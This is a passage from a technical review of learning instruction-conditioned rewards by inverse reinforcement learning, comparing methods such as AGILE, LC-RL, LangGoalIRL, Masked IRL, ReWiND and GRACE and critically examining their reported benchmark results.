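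A new goal would be a harder test for augmented AIRL, because f may have absorbed part of the old goal during training. If the car should now stay in its lane, an engineer can in principle easily change the goal by removing the +15 for changing lanes and writing a new term. But this would leave in place whatever f had absorbed. The car could then still prefer to change lanes, and the engineer couldn't tell from the trained weights.

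## Conditioning the reward on an instruction

With augmented AIRL, an engineer who wants to change the goal has to rewrite part of the reward by hand. If the reward function takes an instruction as an extra input, the engineer can change the goal by typing a new one. The reward network then has to learn what instructions mean, usually from examples of experts carrying them out.

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue for conditioning a reward on the instruction instead of giving the instruction directly to a policy. Their example is the command "go to the fruit bowl". A reward for this command only has to recognise a fruit bowl in the robot's camera images, but a policy has to produce a different route in every house. If the robot gets lost in an unfamiliar house, an engineer can train a new policy there on the same reward. Fu and colleagues concede that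 giving the instruction to a policy is better when further training would take too long or be dangerous.

A request can be unfamiliar because its wording is new, as when someone who used to say "bring me the cup" says "fetch my mug". It can also combine familiar words in a new way, such as "red ball" after training on "red box" and "blue ball", or repeat a familiar instruction in a new building. Most research in the area uses sentences generated from a simple grammar with a small vocabulary, as Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, so new wording is the hardest of these to study.

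### The instruction as an input

With c as the instruction, the reward becomes r(s,a,c). In AIRL, the instruction enters every part of the discriminator:

D = exp(f(s,a,s′,c)) / (exp(f(s,a,s′,c)) + π(a|s,c))

f(s,a,s′,c) = g(s,a,c) + γh(s′,c) − h(s,c)

The shaping function h must also take the instruction as an input, because the value of standing in a corridor depends on where the robot is supposed to go. Suppose the kitchen is to the left of a fork, and an expert turns left 90% of the time when told to go to the kitchen and 5% of the time when told to go to the bedroom. At the optimum, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, so turning left scores −0.11 under the kitchen instruction and −3.0 under the bedroom instruction.

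Each demonstration comes with its instruction, so this approach doesn't need the inference network that methods with latent task variables use. As in SMILe, the discriminator can penalise a policy that ignores the task.

An instruction can also enter the reward through hand-written terms. In *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) learn weights for six such terms, including a penalty for repeated steps, to train a network that turns descriptions of household tasks into programs. Two of the terms compare the network's program with an expert's program for the same task, so the full reward can't be computed for a new instruction without an expert's program for it.

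### AGILE: recognising a finished task

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, simplify the problem by asking only whether the task is finished. Their method, AGILE (adversarial goal-induced learning from examples), trains a discriminator D(c,s) on pairs of an instruction and a state. The positive examples are instructions paired with states in which someone has completed them, so an expert has to supply finished arrangements but not the actions that lead to them. The negative examples are states that the policy visits, paired with the instruction it was following. The discriminator minimises

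(average of −log D over the dataset's pairs) + (average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs)

and the policy gets a reward of 1 at every step where D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This is closer to GAIL than to AIRL, since the discriminator contains neither the policy's action probabilities nor a shaping term. But the discriminator does not take actions as input, so the reward is state-only.

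The labelling causes trouble once the policy starts to succeed. A policy told to put a red circle above a blue square, and which does so, produces a goal state, and the training loss labels that state as negative. For a given instruction, the ideal discriminator outputs

D(c,s) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_policy(s))

where the two terms are the shares of state s in the dataset and in the policy's experience. A good policy may finish the task the same way each time and then stay put. If one goal state makes up 1% of the dataset's examples for the instruction and 2% of the policy's states, D is one third there, and the policy gets no reward for having done what it was told.

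AGILE's remedy is to rank the policy's states by D, discard the highest-scoring ones, and train the discriminator with the remaining share, ρ, as negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results with ρ at 25%, which discards the top three quarters. If the ranking is right, the policy can then spend 75% of its time in goal states before any of them is labelled negative. In a 30-step episode, the policy reaches that limit if it finishes the task by about the eighth step.

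Early in training, nearly all the states the filter discards are real failures, including near misses that would have been the most useful for training the discriminator. With larger values of ρ, learning started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. The filter also makes the discriminator easier to reuse. AGILE's discriminator can keep giving high scores to goal states after the policy has learned to reach them, because the filter removes those states from the negative examples, whereas GAIL's ends up at one half everywhere.

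### AGILE in the block world

The experiments take place on a 5 by 5 grid containing blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent can walk, pick up a block and put it down. Each instruction specifies a spatial relation, such as a red circle directly above a blue square, and is written as a formal expression, not an English sentence. The grammar allows 990 instructions.

After training on all 990 instructions, AGILE's policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but only with an additional training task of predicting rewards. Without that task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the learned reward's early mistakes help, because a reward that is too easy to get at first gives the policy something to aim for. Most of the experiments use a network whose structure follows the grammar of the instruction, but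 a network that reads the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%. AGILE needs a lot of examples for such a small world. With 8,000 goal states it reached about 60%, and the best performance took more than 100,000.

Bahdanau and colleagues left 10% of the instructions out of training, and the policy did as well on these as on the others. The held-out instructions combined familiar words in new ways, so the result shows that AGILE didn't simply memorise a list. However, the goals were probably less new than the instructions. "A above B" and "B below A" describe the same goal states, and by the same reasoning each of the 990 instructions has an equivalent among the others. If the held-out instructions were a random sample, about nine in ten had their equivalent in the training set.

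In a further experiment, the researchers changed the dynamics after training by making all red squares immovable, so an agent told to put a blue circle next to a red square could no longer bring the square to the circle. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward and continued training the policy on it, which raised success to 69.3%.

This is re-optimisation as in the original AIRL experiments, except that it starts from the old policy instead of a new one. It recovered a little over a third of the lost performance. Nearly all the tasks were still possible, so the remaining gap reflects either errors in the reward or difficulty in training the policy out of its old behaviour. Continuing the training on the true reward would have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The instructions were familiar,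 so the experiment doesn't test new language and new dynamics together.

In a second task, the agent had to build shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake" from four blocks. The task has 36 instructions and about 390 million correct arrangements, and the discriminator saw 100,000 of these arrangements. Nobody wrote a reward function for this task, and people judged the results by eye. The agent succeeded in 58% of 200 episodes. Its success rate was 92% with only four blocks on the grid, but 24% with four more blocks of another colour in the way. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, selected using the learned reward.

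### When success counts as failure

AGILE's filter depends on a parameter that must be tuned for each task and on a discriminator that already ranks states correctly. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much damage the wrong labels do and looked for a remedy without these weaknesses.

They used BabyAI, a grid world with English-like commands in which the agent sees only the area in front of it. For some of these commands, a discriminator that takes a single state as input cannot determine whether the agent did what was asked. For "pick up a box in front of you", the last observation shows that the agent is holding a box, but not where the box was at the start. Their discriminator therefore takes the whole episode and the instruction as input, and the policy gets its reward at the end of the episode.

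The diagnostic experiment used the true reward to remove the policy's successful episodes from the negative examples, but never gave that reward to the policy. The filtering cut the experience needed by at least a factor of ten, while ordinary GAIL with an instruction as input solved none of the four levels. The comparison slightly favors the hypothesis, because filtering by the true reward also gives the discriminator information about which episodes failed.

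Their proposed remedy needs no true reward and makes negative examples by pairing episodes from the expert or the policy with the wrong instruction. For example, an expert's trip to the yellow key becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball". A swapped instruction occasionally fits the episode by accident, but once the policy is competent, this happens far less often than the policy's episode fitting its own instruction. Liu and Zhang's later MPG uses mismatched demonstrations in much the same way.

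Swapping gives the discriminator a shortcut. If the instruction mentions a green ball and the room has none, the discriminator can reject the pair without considering what the agent did. When the training data contain only expert episodes, it may also misclassify behaviour that no expert would produce. Żołna and colleagues add further discriminators to address both problems. One ignores the instruction and checks whether the episode looks like an expert's, and another learns to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut short. They report that the method approaches a 100% success rate and needs at least ten times less experience than the baselines. The method gets no help from the true reward, so this result is better evidence than the diagnostic test that the labels were the problem.

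*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) keeps the policy's episodes but treats them as unlabelled. Methods of this kind estimate what share of the unlabelled data is positive and correct the loss accordingly. If 40% of the policy's episodes succeed, for example, the algorithm subtracts 0.4 times the loss that expert episodes would have if they were labelled negative. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimated share, and the true share changes as the policy improves.

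In theory, this problem affects AIRL's discriminator less, because f still ranks actions after the policy has matched the expert. In practice, the discriminator can still overfit to accidental details of the demonstrations.

### Exact rewards for simulated houses

*From Language to Goals* avoids these problems by not using a discriminator. Its method, LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), returns to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with exact calculations. Fu and colleagues wanted to study how well a network learns the meaning of commands, without the instability of adversarial training or the failures of trial-and-error learning. However, training requires a complete map of each house.

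Each training step picks one house, its demonstrations and its command. Dynamic programming then finds the optimal policy for the current reward and calculates how often that policy visits each state. The update to the reward is

sum over s and a of [(expert's visits − optimal policy's visits) · ∇r(o,a,c)]

where o is what the robot sees in state s. The map therefore enters only through the visit counts. The reward network itself receives camera views in four directions, with every pixel already labelled by the type of object it shows, and the words of the command. It can score places in a house for which no map exists.

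The commands have the form "go to X" or "move X to Y" and never give directions such as "turn left". The dataset has 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with 14 objects that the agent can find in different places. Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of the tasks, with ten demonstrations each. They tested on 236 tasks that use new combinations of objects and locations in the same houses, and on 173 tasks in new houses.

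The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The cloned policy learned from the exact optimal action probabilities, which are better data than real demonstrations. For every reward except AGILE's, an exact planner with a map of the test house calculated the best policy.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
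| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The cloned policy's success rate falls from 40.3% to 8.5% in new houses, while LC-RL keeps more than half of its own. GAIL with exact planning does as well as LC-RL in training and about as well on new tasks, but falls 8 points behind in new houses. This fits the view that a GAIL discriminator reflects the training situation more than the goal. But with 173 tasks, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the 8-point gap is only suggestive.

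AGILE did badly here because it learned its policy by trial and error while the others used a planner. It never completed a carrying task. LC-RL's errors include rewarding the agent when it reaches the right place without putting the object down.

The comparison between rewards and policies is not entirely fair, because the planner had a map of each new house and the cloned policy did not. Fu and colleagues also trained new policies by trial and error with deep Q-learning (DQN), which needs no map. A robot would use the reward this way in an unmapped house. The next table shows the results in new houses. The shaping term in the last column uses the optimal value function, which also requires a map.

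| Reward | Exact planning | DQN | DQN with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | 36.4 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Fitted to the true reward | 65.7 | 9.2 | 57.5 |

Without the map, the LC-RL reward does no better than the cloned policy (8.0% against 8.5%). Most of the failure comes from poor exploration. Even the reward fitted to the true one leads to only 9.2%, because an agent that moves at random almost never reaches the goal and so never learns that it is there.

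But exploration is only part of the problem, since shaping raises the fitted reward to 57.5% and LC-RL's only to 14.9%. Fu and colleagues point out that the learned rewards are noisy, with small bumps in places unrelated to the command. A planner ignores the bumps if the reward at the goal is large enough, but a learning agent may settle on one of them and never reach the goal. A reward with the right optimal policy can therefore still be poor for training.

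The commands come from two templates, so none of the tests involve new wording. The tests on new tasks use new combinations of known words, at least for "move X to Y". "Go to X" has only one slot, so its new tasks must mainly be new pairings of a known name with a particular house. The tests in new houses change the layout and appearance of the rooms together but keep familiar kinds of objects.

### Routes that people describe

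In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2021) return to AIRL's discriminator and apply it to sentences that people wrote. They use Room-2-Room, a dataset of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, which a simulator shows as panoramic photographs. Three people described each route, using 29 words on average. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the route.

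Their method, LangGoalIRL, uses the conditioned discriminator from the start of this section. Its reward g depends on the action, so AIRL's guarantee for new dynamics doesn't apply. The method trains the policy on g alone with soft actor-critic, the algorithm whose learned rewards transferred poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

On its own, this basic version barely improved on behavioural cloning. Zhou and Small therefore added a goal generator, a network that works in the opposite direction from the policy: it reads a route and writes an instruction for it. People describe the same route differently, so the generator first draws a random code z from a distribution that depends on the route, then writes the sentence from the route and the code. It learns from the human descriptions by maximising

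(average log-probability of the human's sentence, given z and the route) − KL(code given route and sentence ‖ code given route alone)

which is the usual objective for a network with a random code. Its sentences are plausible but incomplete. For a route through a bedroom into a bathroom, one generated instruction gives the hallway, the bathroom and the sink, and leaves out the bedroom.

LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways:

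- Expert relabelling writes two extra instructions for every demonstration.
- Hindsight relabelling describes a route that the policy took and gives the pair to the discriminator as a positive example. If the policy was told to go to the kitchen and ended up in the bathroom, its route becomes a correct answer to "go to the bathroom".
- Hindsight sampling gives these new instructions to the policy as goals to practise. The policy's attempts produce new routes, the generator describes those too, and the cycle continues.

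Half of the discriminator's positive examples come from the experts and half from relabelled routes, and the policy's practice goals follow the same split.

In ordinary AIRL, the positive examples all come from an expert, so the reward reflects what the expert wanted. With hindsight relabelling, half of them show what the policy did. If the policy went through the dining room to reach the kitchen and the generator wrote only "go to the kitchen", the discriminator learns to accept the detour. The reward then measures how well a route fits a description, which suits a dataset whose instructions describe routes, but it no longer estimates the expert's reward.

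### Familiar and unfamiliar buildings

The table shows success rates after one million steps of interaction, averaged over eight runs, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points. The familiar buildings are the 61 used in training, but the routes are new. The 11 unfamiliar buildings were not used in training.

| Method | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
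| Behavioural cloning | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| LC-RL, adapted | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| LangGoalIRL without relabelling | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| LangGoalIRL | 53.0% | 35.7% |

The LC-RL row is for a modified version of the method described above, because exact planning was impractical in this setting and Zhou and Small replaced it with AIRL and soft actor-critic. This version is almost the same as LangGoalIRL without relabelling, but it lacks the attention mechanism that lets the network focus on the relevant words of a long instruction. The 9-point difference between the two in each column is therefore evidence about the effect of attention. Zhou and Small think AGILE may do worse than cloning because its reward is either 1 or 0, and mostly 0.

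In both columns, the routes are new as well as the instructions. The number of instructions in each part of the dataset is a multiple of three, which suggests that all three descriptions of a route are always in the same part. An agent may fail because it misread an unfamiliar phrase or because it doesn't know how to handle an unfamiliar route, and the success rate combines both kinds of failure. Training on two descriptions of each route and testing on the third would isolate the effect of new wording, and would be easy to do with the same data. Handling larger differences in vocabulary would require broader knowledge of language, which later methods such as *ReWiND* (2025), *GRACE* (2025) and *Masked IRL* (2025) take from pretrained models.

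### What the relabelling contributes

Without relabelling, the adversarial reward scores 0.4 points higher than cloning in familiar buildings and 0.8 points higher in unfamiliar ones. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Relabelling adds another 8.1 and 4.9 points, which is nearly all of the improvement in the table.

Ablations that remove the generator's three uses one at a time show that its benefit doesn't come only from providing more data. These results are for familiar buildings.

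| Expert relabelling | Hindsight relabelling | Hindsight sampling | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 44.9% |
| yes | no | no | 45.0% |
| no | yes | no | 42.7% |
| no | no | yes | 39.9% |
| yes | yes | no | 50.4% |
| yes | no | yes | 44.4% |
| no | yes | yes | 50.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 53.0% |

None of the three techniques helps on its own, and two of them make results worse. Hindsight relabelling alone puts generated sentences only among the discriminator's positive examples. According to Zhou and Small, the discriminator then learns to recognise the generator's sentences and gives them a high reward whatever the agent does. This is the same kind of shortcut as the missing green ball in BabyAI. Adding either of the other two techniques prevents it, because the policy then also trains on generated sentences and its attempts become negative examples. Hindsight sampling alone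 fails because the policy trains on instructions that the reward function hasn't learned to score.

A more common technique, hindsight experience replay, relabels the policy's training data but not the discriminator's. By itself it reached 46.4%, little better than without it. Combined only with hindsight relabelling, it fell to 10.1%, because the policy then trained directly on the sentences for which the reward was far too high. Whether relabelling helps or hurts thus depends on the quality of the reward on generated instructions.

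Relabelling may not need an adversarial reward. Each of the policy's relabelled routes pairs an instruction with a correct sequence of actions, which is the data behavioural cloning requires. Zhou and Small never train the cloning baseline on these pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 8 points would remain without the reward.

### Practice in the new building

The largest gain comes from letting the agent practise in the test buildings. Zhou and Small assume that the agent can move around there but has no demonstrations or instructions. They first clone a policy that ignores instructions and walks as the experts tended to walk. This policy takes 15,000 routes through the new buildings, the generator describes them, and the method treats the routes and their descriptions as demonstrations. After another million steps of training on these demonstrations, success in unfamiliar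 buildings rises from 35.7% to 49.1%.

The final result of 49.1% is 19.1 points above the 30.0% for cloning. Practice in the new buildings accounts for 13.4 of those points, relabelling for 4.9 and the basic adversarial reward for 0.8. This split depends on the order in which one adds the parts, and the practice stage itself uses the generator and the reward. Even so, the gap mostly reflects whether the agent had been in the buildings before.

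A comparison between ways of collecting the routes shows that extra steps alone don't explain the gain. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar buildings for different numbers of routes. "One round" limits the practice goals to the first round of sentences generated from the policy's attempts.

| How the agent collects and uses routes | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
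| Random walking | 27.4% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| Expert-like walking, one round | 43.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Expert-like walking, repeated rounds | 45.2% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 49.6% |

Practising on random routes leaves the agent slightly worse off than no practice, even though it trains in the new buildings in the same way afterwards, so the routes have to resemble ones a person might ask for. Repeated rounds of new goals add 2.2 points with 5,000 routes and 0.6 with 20,000, so they matter less when the agent starts with more routes. In familiar buildings, 15,000 extra routes raise success only from 53.0% to 53.8%. The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from seeing the new building rather than from having more generated sentences.

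Generated instructions can also help without an adversarial reward. In *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019) trained a network on the same dataset to write instructions for unlabelled routes, and used these instructions as extra training data. They found that the small number of training buildings limited the benefit, so they hid some visual features consistently throughout each building to imitate new buildings. They report that training on this material substantially improved their agent's performance in unfamiliar buildings. Zhou and Small quote a success rate of 64.5% in such buildings for this work, as a possible upper bound for their own method.

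That figure isn't directly comparable with LangGoalIRL's 49.1%. Tan and colleagues train their agent on the correct action at every step and on a reward based on the true distance to the target. They also generate routes from a complete graph of each building. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much of LangGoalIRL's gain from practice depends on its adversarial reward.

LangGoalIRL also keeps updating its reward while the agent practises, so the 49.1% doesn't show that the original reward works in a new building. AGILE's test with the immovable squares froze the reward, but used only familiar instructions in a very small world. An equivalent test for Room-2-Room would freeze the reward after the original training, use it to train a new policy in the unfamiliar buildings, and compare that policy with one cloned from the same 15,000 generated routes.

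## Drawing on pretrained language and vision models

Researchers use pretrained language and vision models to choose among rewards that fit the same demonstrations. For example, a person might guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table so that the mug's path curves around a laptop. The person may want to keep the coffee away from the laptop, bring it closer to someone at the table, or both. More demonstrations could show which, but anyone who knows that coffee can damage a laptop can make a good guess from one. Models trained on large collections of text and images contain some of this knowledge.

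Much of this work drops the adversarial game between policy and discriminator. *Masked IRL* returns to the maximum-entropy likelihood, and *ReWiND* trains a network to predict from video how much of a task is complete. *GRACE* has a language model write the reward as a program, and keeps AIRL's loss but doesn't always train a policy against it. Work on language models' own reasoning still uses the full game, with the language model as the policy and solutions to problems as the demonstrations. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that rewards should be learned separately from any policy, so that people can inspect and correct them and use them with other models.

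### Telling the reward what to ignore

Masked IRL builds on LC-RL, a method whose reward takes an instruction as an input. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues used LC-RL in simulated houses. For the robot arm, the state consists of 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of its hand, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. Given the instruction and a description of these numbers, the language model GPT-4o marks each one as relevant or irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.

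The mask affects training through an extra loss. For each irrelevant number j, the algorithm adds random noise to that number alone, which gives a perturbed state s⁽ʲ⁾, and penalises any change in the reward:

L_mask = sum over irrelevant j of |r(s⁽ʲ⁾,c) − r(s,c)|

where c is the instruction. The total loss is the maximum-entropy loss plus λ · L_mask. Suppose the reward has picked up a coefficient of 0.5 on the person's position, because the person happened to sit on the same side in most demonstrations. Noise of 0.6 then changes the reward by 0.3, and training shrinks the coefficient to reduce this penalty. If the mask is wrong and the person does matter, the maximum-entropy loss pulls the other way, so the reward can still use that number. Setting the masked numbers to zero would remove them for good.

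*Masked IRL* compares the two approaches using simulated people who like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop. The researchers trained each reward on 40 preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and measured how often it picked the better of two unseen trajectories. With GPT-4o's masks, setting numbers to zero worked badly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty gave stable gains over LC-RL. Both approaches used the same language model's masks, so the difference between them comes from the loss, not the model's knowledge.

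LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. But LC-RL had no masks, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of GPT-4o's knowledge. Every model was also fine-tuned on demonstrations of the test preferences, so the simulation doesn't show whether a new instruction alone is enough.

A test on a physical robot comes closer to showing this, because it involved no fine-tuning. Two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For unseen preferences, the researchers used each learned reward to choose one of the recorded test trajectories and calculated how much true reward the choice lost. The loss was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. These are good results for new instructions, but choosing from recorded trajectories is an easy test, because the recordings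 would not include the strange behaviour that can emerge when a policy is trained on a flawed reward and that earns a high score from it.

### When the instruction is vague

People often say "stay away" without saying from what. In such cases, Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it to explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstration stays further from the table than the shortest path, the model can complete the instruction as "stay away from the table". When several interpretations fit, the algorithm keeps them all as extra training examples.

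The researchers tested this on six simple preferences, each about one object, with commands such as "stay close" or just "table". GPT-5 recovered the intended command in 76.4% of cases on average. The next table shows the effect on the masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are in fact relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps, and F1 combines the two.

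| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification mostly stops the mask from keeping irrelevant numbers. Recall falls slightly, although the paper describes all three measures as improving.

Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on unseen preferences than LC-RL with vague instructions. This figure overstates the method's benefit because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the right answers.

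### Carrying an intent over to new objects

A mask that makes the reward ignore the table doesn't determine how the reward should score an object absent from the demonstrations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new situation into a familiar one.

Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag. A language model compares the demonstration with less preferred trajectories in the same scene and summarises the intent as "pack art supplies". Later the robot finds modelling clay and a dish scrubber on the table. The language model classifies the clay as relevant to the intent and the scrubber as irrelevant. The robot then calculates the reward as if a paintbrush were in the clay's position, and treats the scrubber as a distractor. The new reward for a trajectory τ is R(T(τ)), where R is the original reward and T is this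 translation.

Amin and colleagues learned the original rewards with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, though any method would work. They tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. Two baselines matched new objects to old ones by appearance or by similar descriptions. These baselines confuse a toothbrush with a paintbrush and miss the clay. A third baseline used GPT-4o, the same language model as GIFT, but without the inferred intent.

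GIFT picked the preferred trajectory more often than any baseline. Its lead over the next best was 20% for packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and 7% for carrying a mug or sweeping items away from a spill. The third baseline is the most informative because it uses the same pretrained knowledge as GIFT. It often rejected relevant objects because it had no information about the person's goal. Part of GIFT's improvement therefore comes from information in the demonstrations.

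The study doesn't show how much the learned reward contributes. Once the language model has identified the intent and sorted the objects, an ordinary planner could get the list of objects to pack from its output. A comparison with that simpler system would show whether the learned reward adds anything, such as information about how to avoid obstacles on the way to the bag.

The original ambiguity can also recur in the intents. A person who packs a paintbrush may want to pack art supplies or only painting supplies, and the clay belongs in just one of these groups. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality. They also bound the error that translation introduces, based on how similar the new state is to the old one. But the language model judges this similarity, so the bound is unreliable when the model misjudges it.

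### Learning progress from video

Masked IRL and GIFT take as input lists of positions and object names, which a robot in an ordinary kitchen doesn't have. ReWiND works from camera images. Its reward function takes the video so far and an instruction, and predicts how much of the task is complete. If a successful demonstration has T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T. For a video paired with the wrong instruction, the target is zero at every frame.

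Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so a network could learn to predict steady progress whatever happens. ReWiND simulates failures by playing videos backwards. For example, it could play a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, stop at the sixth frame, and rewind three frames. The robot then seems to reach for the cup and drop it or back away, and the correct progress values for the rewound frames are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. ReWiND also marks the position of only the first frame, because otherwise the network could predict progress by counting frames.

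Two pretrained general-purpose networks turn images and sentences into lists of numbers. Their weights stay fixed while a small network learns to combine their outputs. The small network trains on 20 simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with five demonstrations each, and on about 356,000 robot recordings from the public Open-X collection. A language model also writes five to ten extra phrasings of each Meta-World instruction.

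*ReWiND* evaluates the reward on 17 other Meta-World tasks, such as closing a door after training on opening one. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The first column measures whether the reward rises during a successful video. The second measures whether it ranks successful attempts above near misses and near misses above clear failures. The third repeats the first with reworded instructions, such as "shut the door" for "close the door". VLC and LIV are earlier rewards based on pretrained vision and language models. The researchers trained both on the same 100 Meta-World demonstrations.

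| Reward | Progress | Ranking of attempts | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| ReWiND without Open-X | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Without the Open-X recordings, ReWiND is about level with VLC in the first and third columns, so its advantage there comes mainly from the extra data. In the second column, it does almost as well without Open-X but much worse without rewinding, so its advantage there comes mainly from rewinding. The second column is the most relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy in training fails most of the time.

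The third column shows results for new wording with the same goal, which is rarely tested. Removing the language model's extra phrasings lowers the correlation from 0.74 to 0.52. Removing Open-X causes a slightly smaller drop.

To test the reward in training, the researchers trained a policy on the demonstrations and then let it practise eight unseen tasks with the frozen reward. After 100,000 steps, ReWiND's success rate, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 79%, about twice VLC's. On a physical robot with two arms, an hour of practice on each of five tasks raised average success from 12% to 68% with ReWiND's reward and from 8% to 10% with VLC's.

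This is good evidence that a frozen reward can teach new goals. The policies also received a bonus whenever they succeeded, and on the physical robot a human supervisor had to signal each success. But in simulation, a policy given only the bonus hardly ever succeeded, so the bonus can't explain the result. The choice of tasks may explain some of it. The researchers picked the eight simulated tasks because the initial policy already behaved reasonably on them, and they found that practice didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task.

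Leakage of the test tasks is less of a concern here than with a large language model, because the frozen networks had no robotics training. That lack of training also limits the reward. It gave a low score to a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because Open-X has no two-armed recordings and the camera didn't show the sponge clearly.

### A reward written as code

GRACE represents the reward as Python code instead of a neural network. A language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes functions that take a state and return a number. The algorithm rates each function by how well AIRL's discriminator separates expert states from the others when the function's output replaces f. Because gradients can't improve a program, the algorithm uses an evolutionary search. It selects functions with good ratings, shows the language model their code and some of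 the states they misclassified, asks for corrected versions, and keeps the best of the old and new functions.

The algorithm can also train a policy on the best function and add the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, which restores the adversarial game. The researchers did this ten times for simulated walking robots. They did not do it for BabyAI's grid world or Android phones, where the function only had to separate expert trajectories from a fixed set of others.

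On BabyAI, GRACE learned from eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL from 2,000. The researchers then trained new policies on GRACE's rewards. The table gives success rates, with a policy trained on the true reward for comparison. The first row averages 17 published levels. The researchers wrote the next three levels themselves, in case the language model had seen the published ones.

| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
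|---|---|---|---|
| Published levels, average | 74% | 54% | 81% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE beats the true reward on the published levels because the true reward comes only on success, while the program also gives credit for getting closer. Its large lead over GAIL is harder to interpret because GRACE's programs read the grid as numbers that encode each object's type and colour, whereas GAIL's discriminator had to recognise the objects in pictures. Some of the gap may therefore come from perception, which would be easy to test by training GAIL on the same numbers.

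The new levels don't settle the question of leakage. Only the matching-door level is informative, because even the true reward rarely works on the other two. There GRACE reaches less than half of the true reward's success rate, which could mean that the language model relied on memory for the published levels or that this level is harder to describe in code. There is some evidence against pure recall, since an early BabyAI program used a wrong colour code and the language model corrected it when given the program's mistakes.

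The matching-door result also shows that a high classification score guarantees little. On every BabyAI level, including this one, GRACE's functions ranked every held-out expert state above every negative one. For the level with two balls, the program sometimes checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both, not where it dropped them. A fixed set of random trajectories contains few examples that would expose such a mistake, but a policy trained on the reward would soon produce some.

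The Android experiment has the same weakness. It used 28 recordings of people operating the Clock app, from the public AndroidControl dataset, and about 800 negative trajectories from other apps. GRACE again reached perfect accuracy, but a program that only recognised the Clock app would also do well on these examples. *GRACE* also reports training curves for three clock tasks in a phone simulator. Its tables compare GRACE with GAIL only on BabyAI and the walking robots, so there is no Android score to compare with the BabyAI gap.

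The published reward program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, partial credit for each correct leading digit, and 100 for the complete time. Anyone who reads it can see that it gives the full 100 before the user has pressed start. An engineer could correct this by editing the program, which isn't possible with a neural reward.

The only direct comparison with AIRL is on the walking robots, where AIRL learned from 200 demonstrations. Masked IRL, GIFT and ReWiND report no adversarial baseline. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of total reward over five runs.

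| Robot | AIRL | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
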